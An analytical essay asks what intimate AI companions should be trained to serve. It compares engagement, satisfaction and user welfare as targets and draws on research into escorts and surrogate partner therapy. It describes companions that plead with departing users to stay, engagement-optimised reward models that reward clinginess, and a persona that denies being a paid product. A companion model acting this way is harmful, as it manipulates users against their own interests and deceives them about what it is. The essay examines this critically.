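# What sexual and romantic AI companions should be aligned to

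## Companion chatbots and what they could be trained to serve

An intimate companion AI is a chatbot that someone uses as a romantic or sexual partner, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. The user types or speaks, and the chatbot answers as a girlfriend, a husband or a vampire, for example. They may say good night, quarrel, or write a sexual scene together in character (erotic role-play). Early, simple versions include the phone game Boyfriend Maker, from 2012, and Replika, from 2017, which is still one of the best-known companion apps. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, later made the conversation fluent enough that many more people began to treat it as a relationship.

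Researchers now commonly define AI companions by how people use them rather than by how they are labeled. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. This definition matters because some people fall in love with software built for office work.

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the right goals, and a system's alignment target is whatever its makers design and train it to serve. For a sexual or romantic companion, the right goal is hard to identify. Someone can enjoy an evening's conversation with a chatbot, pay for another month, wish the next morning that they had gone to sleep earlier, and be lonelier by the end of the year. A company that trains its chatbot to make conversations enjoyable will end up with a different product from a company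 that trains its chatbot to avoid making users lonelier.

### Three kinds of product, and where the money comes from

Dedicated companion apps openly sell a relationship. For *How Deep is Your Love?*, the art and design researchers Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis (2026) listed 51 such services in January 2025 and spent a week chatting on a selection of them. Most let customers pick a ready-made partner or build one by choosing its looks, gender, personality and way of speaking. Subscriptions ran from $5 to $44 a month. Some apps charged extra for faster replies, and one let users give the companion gifts such as a lingerie set or an ugly sweater. The market is active but still fairly small. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a critical report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites the market analysts Appfigures, who counted at least 337 companion apps earning revenue worldwide.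 More than a third had come out in 2025, and Appfigures projected that the apps would together earn a little over $120 million that year.

Character platforms such as Character.AI, Chai and Talkie let users write characters and share them. A visitor can talk to a detective, a dead emperor or a jealous ex, often for free. Romance is one use among several, and advertising can bring in more money than subscriptions. Talkie, known as Xingye in China, is run by the Chinese company MiniMax. According to MiniMax's draft prospectus for the Hong Kong stock exchange, the platform had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and 1.39 million people paid for something on it. It brought in $18.75 million: $11.19 million from advertising, $6.60 million from subscriptions and $0.96 million from credits that users bought inside the app. That is less than a dollar per monthly user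 over nine months. MiniMax records advertising income when a user views or clicks an advertisement, so on such a platform even people who never pay bring in more the longer they stay. Claypool reports that users spend an average of as much as 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, 18 minutes more than on TikTok.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the third kind. They earn money mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to build on the underlying models, and romance is not a main selling point. The categories overlap, though, since Elon Musk's company xAI put flirtatious animated characters inside its assistant Grok and offered them to paying subscribers. Companies can also be tempted to exploit users' emotions without selling romance. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists among its worries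 that AI companies' business incentives could lead their systems to do this for engagement or revenue.

### How many people

Estimates differ widely, mostly because the survey questions differ. In February 2026, 4% of American adults told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship, and 10% that they use them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of American adult internet users as "companion users", defined as anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Only 9% of this group, or about 2.4% of adults online, had used AI for romantic chat.

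Rates are higher among young people. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who have a human partner also talk regularly with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. It cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of those aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. An earlier survey by Willoughby and colleagues reported that one in five American adults of all ages used a romantic companion, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4%. The researchers, who write for two institutes that promote marriage, concede that exact rates are difficult to determine. Most of the figures would be consistent with use by a few per cent of adults and perhaps one in ten people in their twenties.

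Which products they use is less certain. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% of the companion users whom Rainie and Husser surveyed named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. But most of these users were not using companions for romance, and the list of answers didn't name any dedicated romance app. Anthropic found that romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, which it attributes partly to training Claude to discourage such role-play. Even a small share of a very large product's users can be a lot of people. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and if one in a thousand of them treated it as a partner, that would be a million relationships.

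### Feeling as paid work

People have long been paid to show warmth, and sociology has terms for this work. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose employer sold their friendliness as part of the service, and bill collectors, whose job called for the opposite. She called what they did emotional labor, which means managing one's own feelings and their display, for pay, to produce a feeling in a customer. She described two ways of doing it. In surface acting, the worker shows a feeling she lacks, as when an attendant smiles at a passenger who makes her angry. In deep acting, she tries to make herself feel it. For example, she tells herself that a rude passenger is terrified of flying until her irritation gives way to something like sympathy. Airlines taught deep acting in training. Hochschild thought it could cause workers to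 lose track of which feelings were their own.

A companion chatbot also displays affection to produce a feeling in a customer. It is an open question whether the model has anything like feelings, so the distinction between surface and deep acting does not apply neatly. The company's role is almost the same as an employer's, since it decides what the customer should feel and trains the chatbot to produce that feeling. But unlike a human worker, the chatbot does not finish a shift and go home. An escort may sell what the sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein calls bounded authenticity, a real but limited connection inside a paid encounter, and she sets some of the limits herself.

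The testers found an odd version of this on an app called Kindroid. When one tester, who was paying for the service, rudely reminded a character named Victor of this, Victor replied that he was "a person with feelings and boundaries" and not someone to be bought. Čupková and colleagues compare this with clients of sex workers who want the payment kept out of sight, and they suspect that customers may be paying for the denial itself.

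### How a model gets a persona and how users change it

Victor is a persona, a character that a chatbot plays, as distinct from the model that produces the words and the company that runs it. To make one, the company trains a language model further on dialogue or fiction, so that it answers as one party to a conversation. Before the user's first message, the app inserts a written description of the character, with a name, a past, a way of talking and perhaps some things it must never do. The model then produces whatever words best continue that description and the conversation so far. It does not carry one conversation over into the next by itself, so the app stores notes about the user and inserts those too, which users experience as memory. Given a different description, the same model plays a different character. The company can also keep the description and replace the model, and users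 may find that their partner has changed overnight.

People who use a general assistant as a companion often write the description themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on the same survey, found that 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customized its personality.

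The persona sets the role. How well the chatbot plays it, and to what end, depends on feedback. The best-documented case is an early one: Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the character platform Chai did it. They took a model with six billion parameters, tiny by present standards, and trained it on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. Then they gathered 50 million partial conversations from the platform and labelled each reply automatically. Under one scheme a reply *r* got the label *y* = 1 if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and *y* = 0 if not. Other schemes used the button with which a user asks for a different reply, or the stars that users gave when the app asked them to rate one. On these labels the researchers trained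 a second, smaller model, the reward model, to estimate

R(*r*) = P(*y* = 1, given *r* and the conversation so far),

which is the chance that a given reply would earn the good label. From then on the chatbot drafted several replies to each message, four in the early tests, and the user saw only the one with the highest R.

Chai tested this on live users, some with the reward model and some without. The reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention over thirty days by more than 30%. The gain in conversation length grew with more data. With 24 million labelled replies, it reached 50% for even a small reward model and had not levelled off.

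In its simplest form, the first labelling scheme counts a reply as good if the user answers it at all. If a companion says "sleep well" and the user then goes to sleep, that reply counts as bad. Characters can become clingy without anyone at Chai wanting it, because if drafts that keep people typing score higher, the app will send more of them. Qualities without a label will survive only where they happen to accompany a labelled one. This is related to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

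Irvine and colleagues defend their choice by assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back, which would make conversation length and return visits direct evidence of enjoyment. This is partly right, since bored users leave. But both measures also rise when users want to leave and find it hard. None of the paper's four measures (conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention) can be used to distinguish the two cases.

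The larger developers have mostly relied on a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies and say which is better, a reward model learns their preferences, and further training adjusts the chatbot until it tends to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This method rewards approval rather than time. Usage data also influences products through managers, who look at test results and decide which version to release. MiniMax told prospective investors that its growing number of users provides valuable feedback for changing its products rapidly.

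### Candidate targets

*Satisfaction* is how much a user likes an exchange. A company can measure it within seconds and at little cost, from ratings or from people's choices between two replies. Companions already do well by this standard. In the Elon University survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, and 35% said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. These figures total more than 100%, so at least some users reported both.

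*Engagement* covers how long, how often and at what price someone keeps using the product. Subscriptions and advertisements turn it into money, and every app logs it anyway. Knox and colleagues list it among the misaligned objectives that could make companions harmful, and they say the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimized for it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 27% of users felt their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking.

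Knox and colleagues distinguish a person's immediate wants from their wants about those wants. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. *Considered preference* is based on the second kind and means what a user would want from the companion after informed reflection. A company might estimate it by asking users at a calm moment how late they would like to be able to chat, or by asking them three months later whether they are glad of the hours they spent. Both methods are approximations, because the reflection in the definition is hypothetical and can't be recorded. Still, people do seem to have views about their own wants. A fifth of the companion users in the Elon University survey had asked an AI to help them judge whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent.

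*Welfare* means how well the user's life goes over time, including their mood, loneliness, other relationships and freedom to stop using the companion. It can fall while satisfaction stays high, for example through dependence, a reliance on the companion that is hard to reduce and makes the user lose something else they value. Welfare is slow to measure because it always involves a comparison. Knox and colleagues say that a companion causes harm if the user or someone else is worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Willoughby and colleagues found that partnered young adults who use romantic chatbots have less stable relationships, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the chatbots made the relationships less stable or people in unstable relationships were more likely to use them. Randomized trials can better separate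 these explanations, and several now exist.

*Fixed rules* state what the companion must or must not do, whatever the score. For example, it must never claim to be human, and it must end a sexual scene when the user asks. Anthropic has a rule against sexually explicit content. Escorts and other sellers of intimacy also set rules about time, acts, contact or disclosure, but those rules protect the workers who set them. A companion can obey every rule and still have many possible replies to choose from, so a company will usually combine rules with one of the other targets.

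### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user tells their companion they are leaving to meet a friend. The model has drafted two replies. In reply A, the companion pleads with the user to stay, and in reply B, it wishes them a good evening. Suppose the company knows what would follow from each reply.

| | Rating (out of 5) | Extra minutes of chat | Effect on welfare |
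|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: pleads | 4.5 | 12 | −1 |
| Reply B: good evening | 4.3 | 1 | +1 |

A company that trains for satisfaction will send A, because people like to be missed. A company that trains for minutes will send A as well, and by a wider margin. Now let the company count welfare too, with a weight *w*, so that

score = rating + *w* × welfare.

Reply A scores 4.5 − *w* and reply B scores 4.3 + *w*. B scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.1, so a modest concern for the user's life is enough to favor B.

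Suppose next that time on the app earns money and the company adds 0.05 to the score for each extra minute. A gains 0.6 and B gains 0.05, so the totals are 5.1 − *w* and 4.35 + *w*, and *w* must now exceed 0.375. The company has to care nearly four times as much about welfare to send the same kind reply, although nothing about the user or the friend has changed. In general B wins when

*w* > (rating gap + price per minute × gap in minutes) ÷ welfare gap,

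which here is (0.2 + 0.05 × 11) ÷ 2. A fixed rule against pleading with a departing user would have removed A before anyone computed a score, at any value of *w*.

Companies collect ratings and minutes automatically, but they do not routinely measure welfare, the last column in the table. When Anthropic looked, it found that users' language tended to grow slightly more positive during a conversation with Claude, but said it had no data on what happened to the same people over time and had not studied dependence. If a company has no figure for welfare, the term drops out of the score and reply A wins. If it uses a weak proxy, such as the mood of the user's last message, that captures only a tenth of the real difference between the two replies, the welfare gap in the formula shrinks from 2 to 0.2, and *w* has to exceed 3.75 before the companion lets the user go and meet their friend.

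## The girlfriend experience: what escorts sell and what they withhold

In the escort trade, the girlfriend experience, or GFE, is an appointment modeled on a date with an affectionate partner, with conversation, kissing and cuddling as well as sex. Much of this resembles what a companion chatbot offers, but the escort ends the appointment when the hour is up, even if the client would like her to stay. *The Hobbyist and the Girlfriend Experience* (Milrod and Monto, 2012) surveyed 584 men who found escorts through a review website. The men preferred the GFE to every other quality or behavior in a provider. According to Salon (2012), which interviewed Christine Milrod about the survey, most of them cared chiefly that the woman had "a happy and cheerful personality". Milrod said the men were doing nothing they couldn't have done at home and were simply bored with their unpaid partners. Men who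 review escorts as a hobby are unlikely to be typical clients, but they have put the most effort into working out what they want.

### Bounded authenticity

These men were buying what Elizabeth Bernstein calls bounded authenticity. The escort's warmth could be real while it lasted, and both people knew it would end. *Sex Work for the Middle Classes* (Bernstein, 2007) draws on fieldwork in five American and European cities between 1994 and 2002 and on 15 interviews of two to six hours each. It concentrates on white, educated people who had other options when they entered the trade, among them a former social worker and a doctoral student in comparative literature. Bernstein concedes that these workers may not speak for the majority, who have fewer choices. But she argues in *Temporarily Yours*, her book on San Francisco, Stockholm and Amsterdam, that commercial sex in such cities has become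 more like theirs, moving from a quick exchange of cash for sex toward a performance of real connection.

An earlier article, Bernstein's *The meaning of the purchase* (2001), covers the clients' side, based on interviews with 15 men on the American West Coast, 14 of them white. Don, a 47-year-old house painter, liked women and had many women friends, but found that if he slept with one she would want a relationship, and he was used to living alone. Steve, a married insurance manager, had once had a pleasant unpaid affair, but felt guiltier about it than about paid sex because he had become involved in someone else's life. But several of the men told Bernstein that a cold or mechanical woman didn't interest them, and online client guides complained about escorts who watched the clock or wouldn't hug.

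Payment reconciles the two wishes by settling in advance what each side owes, so the client doesn't have to call the next day and the escort doesn't have to wonder whether he will. The sociologist Monica Prasad, whose work Bernstein discusses, interviewed clients by telephone and found that they valued buying sex because it lacked the ambiguity and possible hypocrisy they saw in romance. Carol Queen, a sex worker and writer whom Bernstein quotes, says that "one of the things that people are paying us for is clear boundaries". She compares the arrangement to psychotherapy, where the client can talk about himself for an hour without having to listen to the therapist's troubles.

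A few workers tested this by accident. One, who usually charged $250, liked a client enough to offer him a session for $20, and told another to come for free. Both clients seemed flattered, but neither returned. A male escort phoned a former client to propose sex for its own sake, and never heard from him again after they met. These are anecdotes, and a sudden discount might put a man off for other reasons, but they fit the idea that the limit was part of what the clients were buying.

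Even though they pay, GFE clients feel they must also give pleasure and emotional closeness to get the full value of the experience, according to the consumer study *Buying the Girlfriend Experience* (2011). This makes more work for the escort, who has to appear to receive it. Amanda, one of the women Bernstein interviewed, had clients who asked what she was into and apologized for finishing too soon. She played along, though she said her ideal client was one who finished immediately.

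Jones and Hannem (2018), in *Escort Clients' Sexual Scripts and Constructions of Intimacy in Commodified Sexual Relationships*, define intimacy as access to experiences of another person that most people cannot get. They take this definition from another sociologist and reject the view, held by some researchers, that intimacy requires two people with matching feelings. On their definition, a client can have an intimate hour with an escort even if she is thinking about something else. The definition also explains why the 14 men they interviewed, who came from an escort review forum in Ontario, so valued small exceptions made for them.

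### What each limit does

*Time* is the simplest boundary, and it matters more in GFE work than elsewhere because middle-class escorts usually charge by the hour rather than by the act. A time limit caps how long a worker must keep up the warmth, and lets her see another client or go home. It also caps the client's spending and leaves him the rest of his evening. Because time is limited, clients value getting extra. Jonah, one of the Ontario men, once chatted with an escort for so long that his one-hour booking lasted an hour and three quarters. He had to dress in a hurry when she realized that her next client was due in five minutes. He hadn't paid for the extra time. Jones and Hannem say that clients like him treat extra time as a sign that the woman enjoys their company too.

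*Price* marks the hour as work. Most of the Ontario men thought about $200 an hour was the ideal rate, and a client who has paid it owes nothing more. Changing the form of payment changes the relationship. Ralph stopped paying one escort by the session and took her on shopping trips and vacations instead. Bernstein has observed that such gifts blur the line between paid and unpaid relationships, so that the woman must work harder at the fantasy while remaining a professional. A fee can also distort what happens during the hour. Justin often wanted only to talk, but had sex as well because he had spent all that money.

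Some escorts also withhold acts such as kissing, and some reserve parts of their bodies for their private lives, which the British sociologist Teela Sanders calls bodily exclusion zones. *Different stage, different performance* (Abel, 2011) analyzed interviews with 58 sex workers in New Zealand, many of whom used condoms not only for protection but also to separate sex at work from sex with a partner. When escorts state their limits, clients know what to expect and can go elsewhere. Jonah would not book women who advertised "no kissing", because he felt no connection without it. Ralph accepted the rule on his first visit to a sex worker, but when he went back a week later, she kissed him as he had never been kissed before. He took the kiss as a sign of growing closeness, which it may have been, and it would have meant less to him if she had kissed every client.

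Escorts also use a *working name*, often with an invented life behind it. Sanders calls this a manufactured identity. *It is just acting* (2006), an escort's blog post about Sanders's research, retells the case of Natasha, who told clients that she had been to public school and was waiting for an inheritance, and had a wig, implants and a penthouse to match. The false life protects a worker from obsessive clients and from the stigma of her job, and it gives the client a character he enjoys. Keeping it up with regulars is tiring, because they remember what she said last time. One escort who commented on the post changed only the details she needed to throw off stalkers, such as the college she had attended and the breed of her dog. Clients can benefit from anonymity too. Jonah felt freer with an escort because she didn't really know who he was.

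Natasha's case complicates the use of escorts as a model of honesty. Her clients knew they were paying for her company, but she insisted that they should believe she was the same woman outside work as the character she played.

Many workers limit or refuse *contact between meetings*, since answering a lonely client's messages at midnight is unpaid work. Sometimes the agency or brothel prevents workers and clients from contacting each other directly, which presumably also stops them from doing business without it. Such a rule keeps a client from leaning on a worker all week, but it can also cut him off without a goodbye. Jacob had been seeing a woman at a place with this kind of rule for three or four months when she left, and he had no way to reach her.

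Escorts keep a *private self that is not for sale*. In Spain, both escorts and street workers separate the intimacy they sell from the intimacy in their own lives, although escorts put more emphasis on the authenticity of their service. Sally, a street worker in New Zealand, said of herself at work, "I'm a totally different person". Sheila, who worked for a manager, had a small routine before each shift and another at home afterward, much as an office worker might change clothes after work. This other life gives a client reason not to mistake the hour for a courtship, though he may ignore it. The clients in Bernstein's study boasted of friendships and free sessions, but almost all the workers she spoke to kept clients firmly separate from lovers.

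### The price of meaning it

Abel argues that sex workers mostly protect themselves by becoming someone else at work and really trying to feel the part. She does not share Hochschild's worry that such deep acting harms the people who do it. Abel ran the study in partnership with a sex workers' collective and states her view that sex work should be treated like any other occupation, but she also reports cases where this protection failed. Sally had begun to suspect that her own partner wanted only what clients wanted, and Joan said she was so switched off that she could not switch back on. A few workers, mostly women on the street, relied on drugs to keep work separate from their private lives.

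The protection depends on having a role to step out of. Berg (2017), in *Porn Work, Feminist Critique, and the Market for Authenticity*, studied what happens when customers want no role at all. Feminist and amateur pornography promises viewers less manufactured desire and supposedly gives performers more control. Berg found that performers who work "authentically" tend to give more time and energy for less pay. Those in mainstream productions said that playing a part, for a defined wage, shielded them from emotional strain. The finding comes from a larger project, reported in *Porn Work* (Berg, 2016), that included fieldwork and interviews with 81 workers and managers. It may hold less strongly in a room with one client, because the customer is absent from a film set.

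Some of Bernstein's interviewees would have disputed it. They wanted to be the same person at work and at home, and offered only what they enjoyed giving. Zoey, the former social worker, looked at her massage clients lovingly because they wanted someone to witness their pleasure, and said she was channeling love from the earth. Another commenter on the escort's blog had stopped pretending. She corresponded with men first, met only those she liked, for at least two or three hours, and felt whole. But she said she couldn't work this way if she saw even one client a day. These accounts suggest that people can sell sincerity, but only in small amounts and when their own circumstances are fairly comfortable.

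Much therefore depends on who runs the workplace. Amanda left a house in Berkeley whose owners acted as if it were a cooperative but made the women do the laundry and attend unpaid meetings. She later worked from her own space and advertised online to professional men. For *Sex work and three dimensions of self-esteem*, Benoit, Smith and colleagues (2017) interviewed 218 sex workers in Canada. Among those who spoke about their self-worth, 58% said the work largely supported it, 21% said it harmed it and 21% said it did both. Positive accounts came from 63% of indoor workers and 34% of street workers. Control over the job alone cannot explain that gap, because 78% of the street workers had recently used drugs such as cocaine or heroin, compared with 25% of the indoor workers.

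### When the client falls in love

Some clients fall in love with the sex workers they pay. Christine Milrod and Ronald Weitzer studied 2,442 posts on a discussion board for clients and found that about a third dealt with emotional intimacy between clients and sex workers, according to PsyPost's *New study finds clients want real love from sex workers*. Milrod says that regulars often come to feel deep affection, which can grow into what she calls an authentic love story. In Hong Kong, some men who pay for "compensated dating" likewise describe relationships that started as purchases with clear limits and later lost them.

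Two men in the Ontario interviews responded differently to becoming attached to an escort. Donald, who was 33, noticed that he was falling for a woman of about 23 at a brothel and kept wanting to return. He told himself that she might think he was sweet but didn't care for him and had her own life, and he stayed away. When he went back two months later, she had left the trade, and he was a little sad. Bryan, who was 62, seems to have been content with his attachment. He called one escort "a key component to my emotional landscape" and felt that he was cheating on her when he saw another.

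Things went worse for Joe, who grew attached to the first sex worker he ever hired. She began asking him for money and practical help, while sex and closeness became rare, until he wasn't sure he could still call himself a client. He pitied her because she was pregnant and her circumstances were hard, and he rarely refused. He couldn't afford to see anyone else. The price had stopped being a boundary, because he was no longer paying for anything in particular and there was no limit on how much he might pay.

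Donald managed to stop partly because he could picture the woman's life without him. But he was one of only 14 volunteers, all white, straight and from the same forum. This research is still good evidence about what men want from paid intimacy and what they make of it. It isn't good evidence about their welfare, because no study followed clients to see whether they ended up lonelier or happier than they would otherwise have been.

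### Does selling intimacy damage it?

Many people think that selling intimacy spoils it. Some argue that affection is valuable because a person gives it freely, so a buyer can only get a copy. Sociologists writing about strip clubs have called this "counterfeit intimacy". A broader complaint, which Bernstein associates with the historian Christopher Lasch, is that the market impoverishes sex as it impoverishes everything else. The political theorist Carole Pateman suspects that some clients are really buying domination, because a sizable minority of clients in one city paid prostitutes for manual relief, which a man can easily provide for himself.

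One of Bernstein's clients gave a partial answer when he said that paid sex was more real and human than masturbating. That is plausible, and it shows that he was paying for another person's presence. It doesn't fully refute Pateman, since a man might want company and also want it at his command.

The best-known reply to the general objection is *The Purchase of Intimacy*, by another sociologist, Viviana Zelizer (2005). She points out, with much of her evidence coming from legal cases, that people use money all the time to create, maintain and renegotiate their closest ties. Times Higher Education's *Cupid is no stranger to Mammon* explains that she sees these as "connected lives". People put a great deal of effort and worry into working out which payments suit which relationships. She rejects both the idea that love and money are "hostile worlds" which contaminate each other on contact and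 the cynical alternative that a marriage or a love affair is "nothing but" an economic bargain, or nothing but culture or politics.

Zelizer's account fits the escorts well. A fee for an hour, a vacation and a loan that nobody expects back all involve money, but they made three different relationships, and Joe's was much the worst. She seems right that payment does not automatically corrupt intimacy, though particular arrangements can still harm workers such as Joan or clients such as Joe. Her account also suggests that hiding the commercial terms is worse than having them, because two people cannot work out suitable terms if one of them denies that there are any, as Kindroid's Victor did.

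### A companion with no closing time

An escort's limits come from her own needs. She has to sleep and pay rent, she may fear a stalker, and she may have a partner at home. Whatever goes on inside a language model, it doesn't have to sleep or pay rent, and it has no partner at home. Any limit on a chatbot is a design decision, and the company that makes it often earns more when people use the chatbot more.

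The most obvious difference is *time*. The chatbot can keep going for as long as the user can stay awake. A company that charges a flat subscription has some reason to cap very heavy use, because it pays for the computing behind every reply. But such a cap would cut the user off when the budget ran out, perhaps in the middle of a confession, and the company could then offer to lift it for a higher fee. The company has less reason to cap use if it makes its money from advertising.

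*Price* still exists but is easy to forget. An envelope of cash on the dresser marks an evening with an escort as bought, but a monthly credit card charge isn't tied to any particular evening. In-app gifts are even odder, since Ralph's escort got to go on the vacations, while a lingerie set for a chatbot is just more revenue for the company.

When an escort refuses an *act*, there is a person whom the refusal protects. A chatbot's refusal can protect the user, third parties or the company's reputation, but so far as anyone knows it spares nobody an unwanted touch. (Whether a machine should act out refusals anyway is a separate question.)

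A companion can't justify a *false name* the way Natasha could. She lied to keep a real woman safe, and there is no real woman behind a persona. An invented past is harmless if the user knows it is fiction, but a sincere-sounding claim to be human has no comparable justification. The user is also less anonymous, because a companion app keeps notes on him, while an escort may never learn a client's surname.

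By default, clients can't *contact* an escort unless she chooses to let them, whereas an AI companion is available on the user's phone all day. The company can also have the companion message the user first.

The *private self* is the hardest to replace. Donald could tell himself that the woman had her own life and didn't need him, and it was true. If a user tells himself the same about a chatbot, a writer or a model made up that life, and the company can rewrite it to include him. The user also can't have the privileged access that made Ralph's kiss matter, because anyone with an account can have the same character on the same terms. To make him feel he has such access, an app has to stage it, for instance by having the character say that it has never opened up to anyone like this before.

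If no human is typing, an AI companion can keep up a perfectly "authentic" performance endlessly without exhausting anyone, and the burdens that Berg and Abel describe disappear. But so does the original reason for the limits. An escort ends the evening because she needs to, and nobody has to prove that this does her client good. A company that builds in an ending has to justify it by what users want on reflection or by how their lives go, and we can't learn either from interviews with escorts' clients.

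Some features of the arrangement still make sense without a worker to protect. One is that both sides, here the user and the company, understand that the affection is simulated, that the company sells it, and what it costs. This understanding will not prevent attachment, since some men fell in love with women they were paying, but it gives a person something true to reason with, as it did for Donald. Another is that each session ends, though not necessarily after an hour. A user could choose a bedtime in advance, and the character could then simply say good night.

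The last is to claim nothing beyond what is sold. A chatbot can play a loving girlfriend in a scene that both sides recognize as one, without telling the user outside it that she suffers when he is away or has turned down other men for him. This is stricter than what escorts themselves do, since they fake pleasure and Natasha faked a biography. It is also where the incentives of escorts and companies differ most. An escort who lets a client believe that she loves him may have him turn up at her door, while a company whose chatbot does the same will probably just get another subscription payment.

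## Surrogate partner therapy: paid intimacy with a planned end

In surrogate partner therapy, a client with sexual or emotional difficulties practices intimacy with a trained, paid partner while a therapist supervises. Like an escort, the surrogate sells warmth and sometimes sex, but the stated purpose is to prepare the client for a later relationship with someone else. In Psychotherapy Networker's *Surrogate Partner Therapy* (2021), Mark Shattuck, a surrogate in San Francisco, compared a sex worker to a restaurant, where a satisfied customer may keep coming back, and his own work to a cooking school, which sends its students off "to cook for somebody else".

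### From substitute wife to three-person team

The American sex researchers William Masters and Virginia Johnson introduced surrogates because their treatment relied on exercises with a partner, and some male patients had none. In *Human Sexual Inadequacy* (1970), they wanted the surrogate to act as a "supportive, interested, and cooperative wife". Emelianchik-Key and Stickney (2019), in *Using Surrogate Partner Therapy in Counseling*, say that the early rules forbade the client to ask her personal questions, or even how she was feeling. Critics objected that this made her a fantasy wife. A man who does the exercises with such a partner gets little practice at noticing what anyone else wants, and an endlessly agreeable chatbot has the same drawback. Surrogates today tell clients about their own feelings and preferences.

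In 1973 the social worker Barbara Roberts and colleagues founded what became the International Professional Surrogates Association (IPSA), which trains and certifies surrogates. It had several hundred surrogates in the 1980s and about 100 by 2021. Much of the research comes from Israel, where the sex therapist Ronit Aloni opened a clinic in 1996. More than 500 people have since had treatment with a surrogate there, and the Ministry of Defense pays part of the cost for disabled veterans.

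### How the arrangement works

*Being a Surrogate Partner* (Oreg, Avlagon and Gitlitz, 2024) describes the procedure at Aloni's clinic. A clinician and a doctor diagnose the problem and agree on goals with the patient. The patient and the staff choose a surrogate together, and after one introductory meeting either the patient or the surrogate can decline to continue. If they continue, both take tests for sexually transmitted diseases, which they repeat every three months. They meet weekly, in a coffee shop or in a room at the clinic with a foldout sofa. According to The Jewish Chronicle, this typically lasts three to four months but can go on for years.

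The exercises gradually become more intimate. In Giddy's *Surrogate Partner Therapy Creates Transformational Intimacy*, Vena Blanchard, IPSA's president, describes four phases. The first builds trust through conversation, relaxation and soothing touch. Shattuck begins by asking "May I caress your hand?", then he and the client swap roles. In the second phase, the client gets used to nakedness and sensual touch. Shattuck and his client stand before a mirror, as undressed as the client likes, and each describes his own body from head to toe. The third phase deals with any specific sexual problem and may include intercourse. In the fourth, the client and surrogate learn to say goodbye to each other.

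Clients don't have to go through every step. One of Blanchard's clients, a middle-aged survivor of sexual abuse, could tolerate no touch beyond a handshake. For months they sat eight feet apart. Over three years he let her come closer, touch his hand through a towel and then touch his bare hand. Eventually he managed to take off her dress while she kept a slip on. He then told her that he wanted to save anything more intimate for a girlfriend, and the therapy ended.

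Surrogates report spending about 13% of their time with clients on sexual activities, compared with 32% on other kinds of touch and 18% on reassurance and support. They have some reason to understate the sexual share, since outsiders often assume they are prostitutes. Stephanie Wadell, who directs a separate surrogate association in San Francisco, doubts that clients would come if they did not expect intercourse.

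After every session the surrogate reports to the therapist, who also talks with the client separately. The therapist gets two accounts of the same meeting and can catch a problem that the surrogate or the client has missed or left out. The reporting also has drawbacks. Idan, one of Aloni's surrogates, said that the therapist was there "in spirit" even during sex, and that having to write everything down took something away from the moment. Another, Magen, wasn't sure whether to pass on what a client had told her about his difficulties with the therapist.

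When the client, surrogate and therapist all agree that the client has met the goals, the client and surrogate part permanently. The client keeps seeing the therapist while looking for a partner, so some support remains after the most intimate relationship ends.

### What the code requires

IPSA states in its code of ethics that, within the therapy, the surrogate's "chief focus and primary ethical responsibility is for the client's welfare". It requires the therapist and surrogate to discuss the aims and limits of the relationship with the client, so that the client can make informed decisions. Surrogates ask before each new kind of touch, and they can refuse touch themselves. A client once told Dor, another of Aloni's surrogates, that they had to French kiss because she was paying for the session. He stopped the session and sent her to talk to the therapist about what a surrogate was.

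Under the code, the relationship is temporary, and the client can quit at any time without anyone's permission. Otherwise, the surrogate remains responsible for the client's welfare until all three people agree to end the therapy. A surrogate who wants to stop is supposed to arrange it with the others. Idan once did this with a client who kept insulting him, but Jacob, the escort client in Ontario, did not get an orderly ending.

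The code is weaker on contact outside sessions. It places the relationship "always within the context of the therapeutic situation" but does not explicitly forbid a phone call or a dinner. The legal scholar Ian Freckelton notes that it doesn't bar a personal relationship with the client either. Aloni's clinic prohibits contact between meetings. Many of the surrogates there said that fixed times and places made it easier to be fully present with the client.

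Two other clauses matter for companion design. One states that surrogates' effectiveness depends partly on having fulfilling social and sexual relationships of their own. The other limits their advertising to facts such as their name, training, methods and availability, which rules out promising love. But surrogates can legally practice without joining IPSA.

### How good is the evidence?

The best-known comparison is *Surrogate versus couple therapy in vaginismus*, by Ben-Zion, Rothschild and colleagues (2007). Vaginismus is an involuntary tightening of the vaginal muscles that makes penetration painful or impossible, and the usual treatment ends with exercises that need a partner. The researchers used a clinic's treatment charts to compare 16 women who had worked with a male surrogate and 16 who had worked with their own partners. By the end of therapy, all 16 women in the surrogate group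 had achieved pain-free intercourse, as had 12 of the 16 in the other group.

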